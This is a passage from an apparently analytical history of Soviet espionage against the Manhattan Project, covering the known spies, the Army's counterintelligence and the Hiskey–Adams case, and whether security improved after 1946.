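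More than fifty years later, Hall said he had expected only a brief contact to tell the Soviets that the project existed. Kurnakov's account makes that hard to believe. According to him, Hall offered to arrange further meetings and said that everyone already knew the principle, so what mattered was the progress of the experiments.

Sax became Hall's courier. In the spring of 1945 he took the bus to Albuquerque, the nearest sizable city, where two officials questioned him as he got off. He told them he wanted to see the university, and he attended several lectures there to support the story. To avoid carrying Hall's handwritten notes on the way back, he copied them in milk onto a newspaper and burned the original. A KGB officer struggled to make the writing appear and couldn't read some of the words.

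That summer the KGB replaced Sax with Lona Cohen, an experienced agent who had a doctor's note recommending a long vacation. Hall asked her to wait until 18 August, so she was still in New Mexico when American planes bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This is partly why the KGB's New York station had nothing to report to Moscow about the bombings.

### Greenglass and his family

The KGB learned of David Greenglass while looking for an apartment to use for meetings. In September 1944 Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a group of spies in other fields, recommended his wife's sister-in-law, Ruth Greenglass, as someone who could provide one. The cable reporting this, which the NSA's internal history of Venona reproduces, adds that the Army had called up Ruth's husband, David, and that he was working at the atomic plant near Santa Fe. He had been there since August.

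Ruth agreed to help recruit her husband, David. Rosenberg briefed her twice, and in late November she traveled to New Mexico to see David during his week's leave. She reported that he was willing and had already been thinking about it. He had told her that the laboratory's managers were openly trying to keep information from the Russians, and that this angered left-wing workers who thought an ally should know. His views reached Moscow through Ruth, Rosenberg and a KGB officer, any of whom may have changed the wording.

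Rosenberg admitted that he didn't understand the subject and wanted a KGB officer to question Greenglass. Moscow refused because Rosenberg and Greenglass were relatives and could meet without arousing suspicion. It sent a list of questions instead, including one about work at "Los Alamos, 40 miles from Camp-2". Camp-2 was the KGB's own name for Los Alamos, so Moscow apparently hadn't realized that they were the same place.

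Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at 16 and had studied at technical colleges, but he was not a scientist. At Los Alamos he was a machinist, and later a foreman, in a shop that made molds for the explosive lenses. By his own testimony, he gave Gold sketches of this work and the names of people who might also agree to spy, and also passed on a diagram of the bomb. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted that he had learned far more than his job required.

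The KGB made a mistake by using Gold as the courier for both Greenglass and Fuchs. Its New York station had warned Moscow in December 1944 that it was risky to let one courier handle all the atomic contacts. After his arrest in 1950, Fuchs gave the FBI a description of Gold. Gold led agents to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Julius Rosenberg. The United States executed Julius and his wife, Ethel, in 1953. Ethel's part was smaller and remains disputed, although according to the September cable she, too, recommended Ruth. Greenglass later took back part of his testimony against Ethel.

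### Seborer and the burned paper

The fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, was unknown to the public until *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from FBI files. He was the youngest child in a family of New York Communists and studied electrical engineering at Ohio State University before joining the Army in October 1942. The Army sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer*, the laboratory's explosives division was struggling with its detonators at the time. At the first bomb test, he was in a unit that measured the ground shock.

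The evidence against Oscar Seborer comes from a 1955 conversation between Isidore Needleman, a lawyer, and Jack Childs, a senior American Communist who was secretly an FBI informant. Seborer, his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother had left for Europe in 1951 and vanished into the Soviet bloc, and Needleman asked Childs to help find out what had become of them. Needleman had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, and was an old college friend of a third Seborer brother, Max. When Childs pressed him for a reason, Needleman wrote down the four names, added "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb" next to Oscar's, and then burned the paper.

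Klehr and Haynes matched this story to a 1947 KGB message that Vassiliev had copied. The message describes a group that someone at Amtorg had organized and that included three brothers. One of the brothers, "Godsend", had supplied information from Los Alamos and was now thought to be at a university. Moscow wanted its officers to find out whether he could return to the laboratory. Oscar Seborer applied for a civilian job there in May 1947 and withdrew the application a month later.

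The identification is convincing, but it's much less clear what Seborer gave away. According to the 1947 message, the KGB had created the group in 1945 and had "hardly" used it. Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have supplied the GRU before then, because Needleman knew a GRU officer whose New York apartment contained notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. They also cite a Soviet medal Seborer received in 1964, although their source for it is a post on a Russian blogging site. Some people called him the most damaging spy of all after his exposure, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) argues that the laboratory's own documents suggest otherwise.

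Seborer left no statement of his motives. He died in Moscow in 2015, and a friend who described the funeral said that both brothers had remained Communists.

### Trying to reach Oak Ridge

The KGB also wanted people at the factories, but its efforts there went badly. Its best source on the gaseous diffusion plant was an engineer in New York whose cover name was "Fogel" and later "Persian". The NSA historians never worked out who he was, but Haynes and Klehr used the notebooks to identify him as Russell McNutt, a civil engineer at Kellex, the contractor designing the plant. He was supplying drawings through Rosenberg by February 1944. Until at least that November, the KGB's files describe him as an agent used "without his knowledge", which presumably means he didn't know where the drawings ended up.

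Early in 1945 the company offered McNutt a job at Oak Ridge, where Moscow wanted him. He turned it down. The post had no housing for families and would have paid $80 a week instead of $75. He liked his apartment, and he had put $20,000 into a summer hotel that he ran himself. Moscow told its officers in New York to appeal to his sense of civic duty, promise to make up the money, and suggest that a relative run the hotel. McNutt still wouldn't go, this time because his wife was ill. He began meeting a KGB officer every two weeks, but for most of that spring he had only water supply and ventilation calculations to offer.

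Moscow also deliberately placed one agent at Oak Ridge. "Bir", whom the KGB had recruited in 1935, took a job there on its instructions at the end of December 1944. In August 1945 headquarters noted that repeated attempts to contact him had failed.

The GRU had more success with George Koval, an American who had lived in the Soviet Union, trained with the Red Army and returned to the United States as an agent. His biographer, Ann Hagedorn, says he was motivated by Communist belief and the wish to protect his family, according to The Times of Israel's *He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance*. The US Army drafted him and enrolled him in a technical training program at City College in New York. When it closed that program in 1944, it sent most of the men to the infantry. It picked Koval and about a dozen classmates for the atomic project instead, according to Smithsonian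 Magazine's *George Koval*.

Nobody has shown that the GRU arranged this. Hagedorn can't say exactly how it happened, and *How a Jewish spy infiltrated the U.S. atomic program* (St. Louis Jewish Light) calls it an exceedingly lucky break.

At Oak Ridge, Koval monitored radiation, a job that required a top-secret clearance, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. His duties took him all over the site, so compartmentalization could do little to limit what he learned there. A 2021 CIA review of Hagedorn's book describes him driving around Oak Ridge in an Army jeep every day and meeting his handlers in New York when he was on leave. In June 1945 the Army moved him to Dayton, where the chemical company Monsanto produced polonium for the bomb's initiator.

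### Soldiers whom the Army sent

Greenglass, Seborer and Koval, three of the six known spies, entered the project as soldiers whom the Army assigned to secret sites. None of them had to apply for the work, and no Soviet officer is known to have asked them to seek it. When the KGB was trying to persuade McNutt to move to Tennessee, Koval was stationed there and the Army had already transferred Seborer from there to Los Alamos.

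This supports the custody claim's point about access. An employer who hires volunteers for secret work can reject doubtful applicants, and the prospect of a background check can deter others from applying. In 1942 Hiskey offered to get a KGB agent a job on the project, then decided not to recommend him because the FBI might discover the man's Communist record. The Army, by contrast, was short of people with technical training and filled places from a pool of drafted men, so it ordered men into jobs they might never have applied for.

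The support is limited, though. The draft existed because of the war, and a civilian agency running the same project could have borrowed drafted engineers too. Two of the four spies at Los Alamos were soldiers, but soldiers made up a large part of the technical staff there by the end, so they may not have been overrepresented. Fuchs and Hall, who as far as anyone knows gave away the most from the laboratory, both arrived as civilians. The British government vouched for Fuchs, and a Harvard professor recommended Hall.

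Military rules also made it harder to run a spy. When the Army drafted Hall, it left him in the same job, as he had predicted to Kurnakov, but he now needed special permission to leave the site. The New York station complained that this would complicate meetings and that it would have to study the rules on furloughs. Fuchs could get away for only one day a month. These restrictions help explain why deliveries from Los Alamos came several months apart, but they did not prevent them.

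The Army's assignments gave Soviet intelligence better access without any extra effort on its part, so none of this shows whether military control makes a rival try harder, which is the other half of the custody claim.

### Volunteers and recruits

Leaving out Hiskey, two of the seven spies in the table volunteered, four were recruited, and Koval was already a trained agent. Some of these cases are hard to classify. The KGB's file describes Fuchs as a GRU recruit, although he seems to have offered his services first. Greenglass was recruited, but said he had been considering spying before anyone asked. Nunn May, a British physicist and a Communist since before the war, said in his confession that someone had contacted him in Canada, but a 1943 KGB memorandum already lists a "May" in London among the scientists both services were pursuing.

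Even the recruits mostly came through friends and relatives. Rosenberg brought in McNutt and, through Ruth, her husband. Needleman knew the Seborers because he had gone to college with Max. These intermediaries belonged to a New York Communist milieu much older than the Manhattan Project, and they looked for recruits among people they already trusted. Ruth's husband was a 22-year-old machinist, an unlikely first choice for an intelligence service targeting important physicists.

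The KGB's sources in Britain fit the same description. "Eric", the scientist in Cambridge who copied American reports, appears in Vassiliev's notes as Bertel Broda. Broda wrote his first account of the work on his own initiative and gave it to a friend to pass on. He hesitated to meet a Soviet officer, and hoped the officer wouldn't be English, because he found English comrades indiscreet. The KGB once paid him more than his expenses, which offended him.

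Melita Norwood, codenamed "Tina", was a secretary at a British metals research association made up of private firms. The KGB recruited her in 1935, long before the association held any of the government's secret atomic papers. By June 1945, the KGB had obtained all the atomic material in her office, more than 35 reports.

Volunteers matter for the targeting claim because they don't need orders from a headquarters. A state program could attract them even if the rival government gave it no special attention. Hall's case is the best evidence for this. He feared what one government with the bomb could do to another, and it's hard to see how a company's new explosive would have caused that fear. Greenglass's complaint was also about a government's decision to withhold information from an ally.

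But the argument shouldn't rest too heavily on Hall. He already admired the Soviet Union, and a private firm with an atomic bomb might have frightened him as well. Other people at Los Alamos shared his objection to the secrecy without becoming spies. Early in 1945 a young physicist who lived with Hall told him he would inform the Soviets if he had the chance. Hall hinted that he had already done something of the kind. The physicist took back what he had said and moved out two weeks later, though Hall was confident he wouldn't report the conversation. The KGB heard this story only through Sax, but if it is accurate, more people sympathized than would act, and sympathizers also protected a spy by keeping quiet.

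### Why so few were enough

Six spies in a peak workforce of 125,000 is 0.0048 percent, or about one worker in 21,000. Including Hiskey and "Bir" makes it about one in 16,000. Even if there were ten times as many spies as the original six, they would make up less than 0.05 percent of the workforce.

These averages are a poor guide to the risk at any particular site. If every worker had been equally likely to spy, at one in 21,000, a laboratory of 5,000 people would have had about a one in five chance of containing at least one spy. Los Alamos employed at most a few thousand people, and it had four. This may be partly because investigators looked hardest there. Los Alamos also had the most young scientists from left-wing campuses, and the Army kept sending technically trained soldiers there.

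Most of the project's 125,000 workers knew no secrets worth the risk of passing on. They poured concrete or watched dials, and many didn't know what their plant was for. A spy at Los Alamos could describe the problem the whole project was trying to solve. The laboratory's open discussions made this easier and also let staff learn about other sites. In May 1945, Soviet intelligence officers in New York used information from Hall, a junior physicist at Los Alamos, to send Moscow a list of the work being done at Hanford, Berkeley, Chicago and Montreal. The list also gave the location of the planned bomb test and outlined four ways of separating uranium.

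Secrets are also easy to copy. Hall's first report was short enough for Kurnakov's wife to take out of the apartment on a moment's notice, and nothing went missing from Los Alamos that anyone could have noticed. A second spy was still useful because Moscow could check his information against the first spy's. As far as anyone knows, the Los Alamos spies were unaware of one another, so agreement between their reports was evidence that the information was accurate.

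A small number of spies was less effective at gathering information about the factories. Fuchs understood the theory of gaseous diffusion, but one person couldn't remember the details of a plant that size. The best material McNutt delivered that spring was an equipment plan for one building and four pages of blueprints.

### The spies nobody has counted

The people in the table are known because their secrecy failed. A Soviet code clerk defected in Canada and exposed Nunn May. American codebreakers found Fuchs, and his courier led to Greenglass. A KGB officer put Hall's real name into a cable before giving him a cover name. Needleman confided in an informant. Koval escaped public notice until November 2007, when Vladimir Putin honored him as a hero. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Putin may have learned of Koval only the year before, when he saw a portrait at the opening of a GRU museum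 and asked who the man was.

The number of known spies has therefore kept rising. In 1951 the Joint Committee listed three people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely passed them on: Fuchs, Nunn May and Greenglass. Only two of them had worked at American sites, compared with the six spies in the American project whose names are public today. The public learned about Hall in 1995, Koval in 2007, McNutt in 2009 and Seborer in 2019. The FBI had known about Seborer since 1955 but couldn't investigate him openly without putting Childs at risk.

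The sample also leans toward the KGB, whose cables and files are now partly public. According to the NSA's history, Venona contains just one GRU message about atomic energy. A GRU agent who worked alone, had a careful courier and never attracted a president's attention could easily be missing from every list. We can't tell whether such people were mostly volunteers, recruits or soldiers, so the proportions in the table might not hold for all the spies.

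Some names on past lists of spies were wrong. The NSA historians thought "Kvant" was Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, but Vassiliev's notes point to Boris Podolsky. They also suspected "Ramsay" in the cables was the Los Alamos physicist Norman Ramsey, but it was the KGB's cover name for Hiskey. In the early 1990s, former KGB officers told stories about a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus". Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet or Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive.

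At least one real source, whoever left the secret document at the Soviet consulate in the summer of 1944, remains unnamed in these records. Moscow found the document extremely interesting, and other sources confirmed its contents.

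## What American security files show about protection under the Army

As far as the published records show, Army investigators did not identify any of the six spies in the American project before the war ended. They did identify Clarence Hiskey in Chicago and a group of Communists at Berkeley. Those two cases are the best evidence of what the Army's protection could do.

### How the Army guarded the project

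The Army inherited a small security system from the civilian office that had run the uranium work. In June 1942 Colonel Marshall added a section to protect plants and papers, and Major John Lansdale ran a counterintelligence group for the project from the Pentagon. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Lansdale visited the Army's regional commands and had each one choose an officer who would bypass the commanding general and report to Lansdale. Lansdale answered to Groves. When the War Department decided late in 1943 to hand this kind of work to the regional commands, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into the Manhattan District to keep control of it. The project got its own Counter Intelligence Corps detachment on 18 December 1943, according to the U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*. The detachment eventually had eleven branch offices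 between New York and Pasadena.

Employees went through a routine clearance. Investigators looked harder at people whose first check had turned up something worrying or too little information, and at scientists who had recently come from countries under Axis control. A bad result didn't always mean rejection. The project was short of scientists, so its leaders weighed the risk of hiring someone against what that person could contribute.

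Compartmentalization was supposed to limit the damage if an untrustworthy person received clearance. Under civilian control it had applied mainly to research, but the Army extended it to nearly everything, including purchasing. Officials split up plant blueprints so that no single reader could work out the overall design, and they spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers in the magnetic separation plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, agreed on which subjects Chicago and Los Alamos could discuss and who could discuss them. They excluded weapons, production reactors and schedules.

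Many scientists hated these rules. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that it was like working "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the separation of uranium-235 by eighteen months. He also thought that important matters gradually leaked through anyway. Theodore Hall learned enough at Los Alamos to report on several other sites, which suggests that Szilard was right about the leaks.

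The project's censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had been reluctant to agree, fearing the request might do more harm than good. Late that year several Tennessee newspapers still mentioned secret work at the Oak Ridge site to produce a weapon that might end the war.

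The censors understood that silence can give a secret away, as it had to Georgy Flerov. They let local newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some news about the sites, since a complete blackout would have attracted more attention. Los Alamos was isolated enough for a total ban on news coverage. The Army began censoring mail there in late 1943, but this was little use against Hall and Fuchs, who gave their notes to couriers in person.

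The Army also placed undercover agents in laboratories and plants and had others follow suspects. The agents posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014), drawing on the Army's own history, reports that one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years and another was hired as a bellhop and became bell captain within a few months. Oppenheimer, Compton and two other leading scientists had bodyguards from the counterintelligence detachment almost all the time. One security officer suggested telling Oppenheimer that his bodyguards were there to protect him from Axis agents, and also having them watch him.

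### What the investigators counted

Groves commissioned an official history of the project in late 1944. It runs to thirty-six volumes, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, and the volume on security became public in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, published the volume's main figures. Investigators handled more than 1,000 general subversion inquiries, more than 1,500 cases in which project information had reached unauthorized people, about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases.

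Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, according to the FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons comparing the energy in uranium-235 with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

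Some later accounts treat the suspected espionage cases as real ones. Batvinis (2014), in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, reproduces a New York Times article that reported them as "100 confirmed cases of espionage" and the suspected sabotage cases as 200 acts of sabotage. The National Counterintelligence Center also writes of about a hundred "instances" of espionage. The mistake is easy to show for sabotage, because the same center found no incident that investigators could definitely trace to enemy agents. Rust and dirt in the cooling oil caused the first large magnets at Oak Ridge to fail. Someone drove nails into power cables at the diffusion plant, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

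Nobody has published a case-by-case list of the hundred espionage suspects. The count reflects how often investigators were worried, which depends on how many investigators there were and what they thought suspicious. It doesn't measure how many spies there were or how hard the Soviet Union was trying, so it's weak evidence for the targeting claim. It also isn't evidence that the people the Army never suspected were innocent.

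The Army historians who compiled these figures judged the Army's success by the cases it had found. They wrote that prompt action in each case had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood dates this judgment to 1944, while the Times article dates the security report to December 1945. By the earlier date, Fuchs had already given Harry Gold the theory of gaseous diffusion. By December 1945, he had also given away the implosion design, and a defector in Canada had exposed Allan Nunn May. Few people knew about the defector, so the historians may have been uninformed rather than complacent.

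### The inquiry at Berkeley

In October 1942 a leading West Coast Communist advised a fellow Party member at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory to keep his job there so he could learn about its secret work. By February 1943 the FBI and Army counterintelligence knew that information from the laboratory was reaching Soviet officials. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, employees passed it to local Communists, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco.

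The FBI then learned that on 10 April a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Zubilin, had given money to Steve Nelson, a member of the American Communist Party's national committee, at Nelson's home in Oakland. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover reported this on 7 May in a letter to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's close adviser, which appears in the CIA's *The American Response to Soviet Espionage*. Hoover wrote that the money was for placing Communists in industries doing secret war work, but did not mention an atomic bomb. The FBI's *The Case of the Mysterious Russian Letter* (2005) says that Zubilin wanted to get people into the Berkeley laboratory, and that the FBI passed the matter to the War Department, which had jurisdiction.

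Army investigators soon identified the suspects. The laboratory dismissed them. The Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where it could watch them.

It's not clear how much these men gave away. The National Counterintelligence Center treats the leak as real and serious. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the Berkeley allegations in a separate part of its 1951 report for charges that no court had tested. Klehr and Haynes (2023) write in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* that the Army's project excluded Joseph Weinberg, one of the accused physicists, before he had learned any secrets.

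In late August 1943 Oppenheimer told Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who was running the Berkeley inquiry, that a friend at the university had acted as a go-between for the Soviet Union. He refused to name the friend, Haakon Chevalier, until Groves ordered him to. The university dismissed Chevalier, who taught Romance languages. The National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that he passed on any secrets. Less than a year later another scientist, apparently the chemist Martin Kamen, lost his job after meeting Soviet consular officials. The center says he discussed reactors and the newly arrived British scientists, but Klehr and Haynes find no evidence that Kamen gave away much.

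The Army believed it had ended Soviet spying at Berkeley. The KGB's scientific spying on the West Coast did lapse from 1944, which partly supports this. But the KGB blamed the lapse on a shortage of trustworthy officers, and the Army's pressure may have had little to do with it.

Meanwhile the FBI received a better lead. On 7 August 1943 someone mailed Hoover an anonymous letter in Russian that named more than ten Soviet officials as spies. Parts of it were absurd, such as the claim that Zubilin secretly worked for Japan and his wife for Germany. But the writer also said that Semyon Semenov, an engineer at the Soviet trading company Amtorg, was robbing American war industry of its secrets and would be "very easy to follow". Semenov was then in charge of Gold, who began meeting Fuchs six months later.

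The FBI opened a large investigation of Soviet diplomats and American Communists, called COMRAP, but didn't arrest Gold until 1950. In fairness, Semenov ran other people, and there was no mention of the bomb in the letter. But this is about as close as American investigators came during the war to the route by which Los Alamos's secrets later reached Moscow.

### Hiskey and Adams

Hiskey and his wife were active Communists at the University of Wisconsin, where he earned a doctorate in chemistry. In 1941 a former teacher warned the FBI about his politics. Professors who had known him told Army investigators that he was "an out-and-out Red". He got secret work at Columbia anyway, and the chemist Harold Urey cautioned him at least once about discussing it with unauthorized employees.

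Arthur Adams, his contact, was a GRU officer who lived in New York without diplomatic cover. He was in his late fifties, wore bifocals and built-up shoes, and had bad lungs. He had entered from Canada in 1938 as a Canadian businessman. A man claiming to be his uncle had sworn that Adams was born in Toronto, and the notary who took the oath was secretly a Communist. The company that supposedly employed Adams had no inventory and had never reported any income.

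Hiskey later told the FBI that they had met in a New York record shop in the autumn of 1941 and become friends because they both liked left-wing songs. Hiskey moved to Chicago in October 1943 to work in the project's laboratory, and there they had supposedly talked about plastics, including his idea for a seamless ping-pong ball. Klehr and Haynes, who give the fullest account of the case, think both men were lying about the relationship.

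On 13 June 1944 the GRU in Moscow received a letter from Adams, with about 1,000 pages on film and samples of uranium and beryllium. He attributed the material to "a highly qualified specialist". The letter wrongly put a plutonium plant in Mississippi. In August the head of the GRU sent 3,869 pages from Adams to Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the officials overseeing the Soviet bomb. These figures come from Russian archives. Elsewhere Klehr and Haynes give a total of nearly 4,000 pages, so the two batches may overlap.

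By late August the Army had already dealt with Hiskey. Earlier that year it had received a tip that he was a Communist, and its investigators had seen him meeting a man they later identified as Adams. They broke into Adams's hotel room and found books on atomic theory and notes that seemed to concern the project. Hiskey held a reserve officer's commission, so the Army called him to active duty.

The day after his orders arrived, Hiskey met Adams in Chicago and flew to Cleveland on a reservation Adams had made. An undercover Army investigator sat next to him on the plane, and Hiskey told him that capitalism had to be abolished and that some people would lose their heads in the process. In Ohio, Hiskey arranged for John Chapin, another project chemist, to meet Adams. Chapin gave Hiskey a key, which Adams would later return to Chapin to prove who he was.

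A few days later Hiskey left for a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. During the trip, another investigator searched his luggage and found seven pages of top-secret notes outlining the whole project. The Army took the luggage. Regulations required Hiskey to report the loss, but he never did. The Army later moved him to Hawaii to work on flamethrowers.

Those seven pages could have supported a prosecution or a court-martial, because Hiskey had orders to turn in all his notes when he left Chicago. But a trial would have drawn attention to a project whose existence was secret. The Army was content to have him far away and turned Adams over to the FBI.

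In late September FBI agents saw Adams meet Chapin. In early October they broke into Adams's hotel room, and in a locked briefcase inside a locked closet they found notes about an Oak Ridge plant and the sources of the bomb's raw materials. About a month later Adams left a friend's apartment with a heavy suitcase and put it in a car belonging to Pavel Mikhailov, the acting Soviet consul and head of the GRU in the United States. The FBI had no proof of what was inside, and Mikhailov took the suitcase away.

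By January 1945 Adams knew that the FBI was watching him. When he seemed ready to leave the country, the FBI asked the Army what to do. The Army did not want him to leave, but it also did not want an espionage trial, which would "bring the project out into the open". The government instead prepared a sealed complaint about his immigration papers and draft registration, to use only if he tried to flee. In February he evaded surveillance by jumping into a taxi in the middle of the night. Agents found him on a train and followed him to Portland, Oregon, where he noticed them and bought a ticket back to New York.

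After Hiroshima, the original reason for avoiding a trial no longer applied. The FBI pressed for action, but the Justice Department was in no hurry, and the evidence was poor. Prosecutors couldn't use what agents had found in illegal searches. Chapin did not admit until 1946 that Hiskey and Adams had asked him to spy. FBI agents had never seen Hiskey and Adams together, because the Army had handled that part of the case.

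On 4 December 1945 a New York newspaper published a thinly disguised story about Adams. Mikhailov left the country ten days later. In January Adams talked for an hour and a half with one of the agents following him, and at one point he cried. The FBI hoped he might defect, and Hoover approved an interview, but Adams disappeared for good on 23 January 1946, the day the approval came through. He reached Moscow, though nobody has established how. Hiskey refused to answer most questions before Congress, was acquitted of contempt, and died in 1998 without admitting anything.

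It is not certain what Hiskey gave Adams. Klehr and Haynes identify Hiskey as "Kemp", the source whom Russian accounts credit with the 1944 documents, mainly because a Soviet message of 1948 described "Kemp" as completely exposed and Hiskey was the only atomic spy who fitted that description. Their case is convincing, but it doesn't show that Hiskey supplied every page. Adams stayed at a Chicago hotel at least eight times between December 1942 and September 1943, before Hiskey moved to the city, so he may have had another source in the laboratory.

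Secrecy both hurt and helped security in this case. It protected Adams from an espionage trial and kept other project workers from learning that a spy had been among them. But quietly moving Hiskey stopped the leak faster than a trial would have, and Soviet intelligence apparently got nothing more from him. The Army could move him because it could call up a reserve officer and send him anywhere, while a private company could only have fired him.

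### Why the others got through

The Army put much of its effort into keeping the project secret from everyone, including the American public and most of Congress. The Joint Committee estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian work, but that only a few hundred of them knew enough to give a rival broad information about it. Because the project's existence was a secret, the Army had to keep all 200,000 quiet. The committee thought this had left too little effort for screening the few hundred.

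The project's need for money from Congress made it harder to keep secret. Officials hid the early spending inside the Army's engineering budget. By 1944 they expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so they told three House leaders about the project in February and four senators in June. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the committee that approved the spending, still hadn't been briefed, and he demanded to inspect the sites. War Department officials and a colleague talked him out of objecting in public by promising him a visit, which he made in May. Fuchs gave Gold his notes from Los Alamos in February, the same month Engel made his demand.

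The division of work between agencies made things worse. Under a February 1942 agreement, which the CIA reproduces, the FBI handled espionage cases involving civilians, while Army intelligence covered the military establishment and everyone under its control, including civilian employees. The atomic project fell to the Army, and the FBI had no responsibility for investigating the project's staff until 1947. The Joint Committee partly blamed this for the clearance of people with Communist pasts, such as David Greenglass. Hiskey's case supports that criticism, since the FBI had heard about his politics three years before the Army acted. But the FBI also had Semenov's name and missed Gold, so it might not have caught Fuchs or Hall even if it had been in charge.

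The shortage of scientists explains some risky appointments, above all Oppenheimer's. He had given money to Communist causes until 1942, and his wife and brother had been Party members. In June 1943 Pash reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Party. Groves ordered him cleared in July "irrespective of the information which you have", because he thought Oppenheimer was essential to the project. The KGB never managed to recruit Oppenheimer. Most of the people who did spy were too junior for anyone to make such an exception. Hall was 18 when he arrived, and Greenglass was a machinist. In their cases the difficulty was that the Army needed so many people quickly.

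Fuchs, by contrast, got in on the word of the British government. It gave written assurances that he, Nunn May and the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo were trustworthy, and the Army accepted them without asking what they were based on. Britain was a sovereign ally, and the Quebec Agreement had left clearances to the agencies that would carry out the agreement. In 1941 the British had learned of Gestapo reports that named Fuchs as a Communist, but they had no way of checking them. If the Army had asked for the evidence, it might have discovered the reports, but it might also have dismissed them because the Gestapo was not a neutral source on a refugee. Fuchs gave his colleagues no reason to suspect him, because he was scrupulous about security rules and avoided talking politics.

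The transfer of British staff therefore created a security risk beyond the increase in the number of people. American officers could, at least in principle, investigate a young physicist from New York, but for Fuchs they relied on another government's judgment. This supports the access claim, though only for a state project that shares its work with an ally.

Groves defended his choices for the rest of his life. He wrote that security decisions had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount." In a television interview, Groves (1963) maintained that he had seen almost from the start that the project should keep its secrets from Russia as well as from Germany and Japan. He reasoned that the American people were paying for the work, so it wasn't his to give away. But he also said that the major purpose of secrecy was complete surprise when the bomb was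 used, and that Roosevelt had kept even the State Department out of it.

By that standard the Army succeeded. Investigators found no Axis espionage against the project, and the bomb did surprise Japan. The Times article's charge that the government had a "huge blind spot" about Soviet spying is too strong, given what the Army did at Berkeley in 1943. But Groves was speaking long after the Cold War had made foresight about Russia look good, and the wartime record suggests that he ranked the Soviet threat below speed and surprise. Those priorities were reasonable for a general told to shorten the war, but they meant accepting some risk of losing secrets to an ally, and he underestimated how much he was losing.

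### Whether security improved after 1946

The Joint Committee stated in April 1951 that, as far as anyone knew, no spy had breached American atomic defenses since the middle of 1946. Later evidence has largely supported that statement, although the committee was wrong about how many spies there had been before then. The spies publicly identified since, including Hall, Koval and Oscar Seborer, all did their known work on the project during the war.

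The best support comes from a message of 28 October 1948, in which Moscow headquarters told a senior officer in New York that the results of atomic spying were "unsatisfactory". Hall, Greenglass and Seborer no longer worked at Los Alamos, and "Kemp" was useless because the Americans had exposed him. American codebreakers never read this message, which became public with Vassiliev's notebooks. Moscow had little reason to invent failures when writing to its own officer, though it might not have told him about agents whom someone else was running. "Kemp" belonged to the GRU, so the writer knew something about that service's sources too, but the GRU's files remain mostly closed.

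The committee also counted only breaches on the American side. Fuchs returned to Britain in June 1946 to take a senior job at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, and kept passing secrets to Soviet intelligence. He took with him what he had learned about American weapons, including early ideas for the hydrogen bomb, and better defenses at Los Alamos could not stop him from sharing it.

Clearances became tighter after the war. The Atomic Energy Act required the new civilian commission to find that a person's access would not endanger the country, and from 1947 the FBI investigated the staff. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, from a 1954 hearing, Groves contrasted this with his own practice. As he read the law, even a 5 or 10 percent chance of danger was enough to refuse someone, however useful that person might be. He said that under this rule he would not clear Oppenheimer,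 whose clearance he had ordered in 1943.

The new rules can't have ended the wartime leaks, because the known breaches stopped before the FBI took over. Soviet intelligence lost its agents at Los Alamos mainly because the Army discharged its soldiers and the British went home after the war.

Defections help explain why it didn't replace them. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk at the Soviet Embassy in Ottawa, went to the Canadian authorities with papers that exposed a spy ring that included Nunn May. Canada began making arrests the following February. By then the GRU had also lost Mikhailov and Adams from New York. Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had been a courier and handler for the KGB, gave the FBI a long statement in November 1945. The KGB, which had just drawn up its plan to expand atomic spying, soon heard about her statement from Kim Philby, its agent in British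 intelligence, and broke off contact with many of its American sources.

Bentley knew little about the bomb, but she named Abraham Brothman, an engineer who knew Gold. The FBI questioned both men in 1947, and they gave a false story. A jury later convicted Brothman of persuading Gold to lie to a grand jury. Gold stayed free until 1950, so the defections disrupted Soviet networks much more than they revealed the atomic spies.

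Tighter clearances probably mattered more for keeping new spies out, though that effect is harder to document. Seborer, who tried to return to Los Alamos in 1947 but withdrew his application, may be an example. Nobody has shown why he withdrew, but he would have had good reason to avoid FBI questions about his family of New York Communists.

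## What Soviet spies took from companies and other programs

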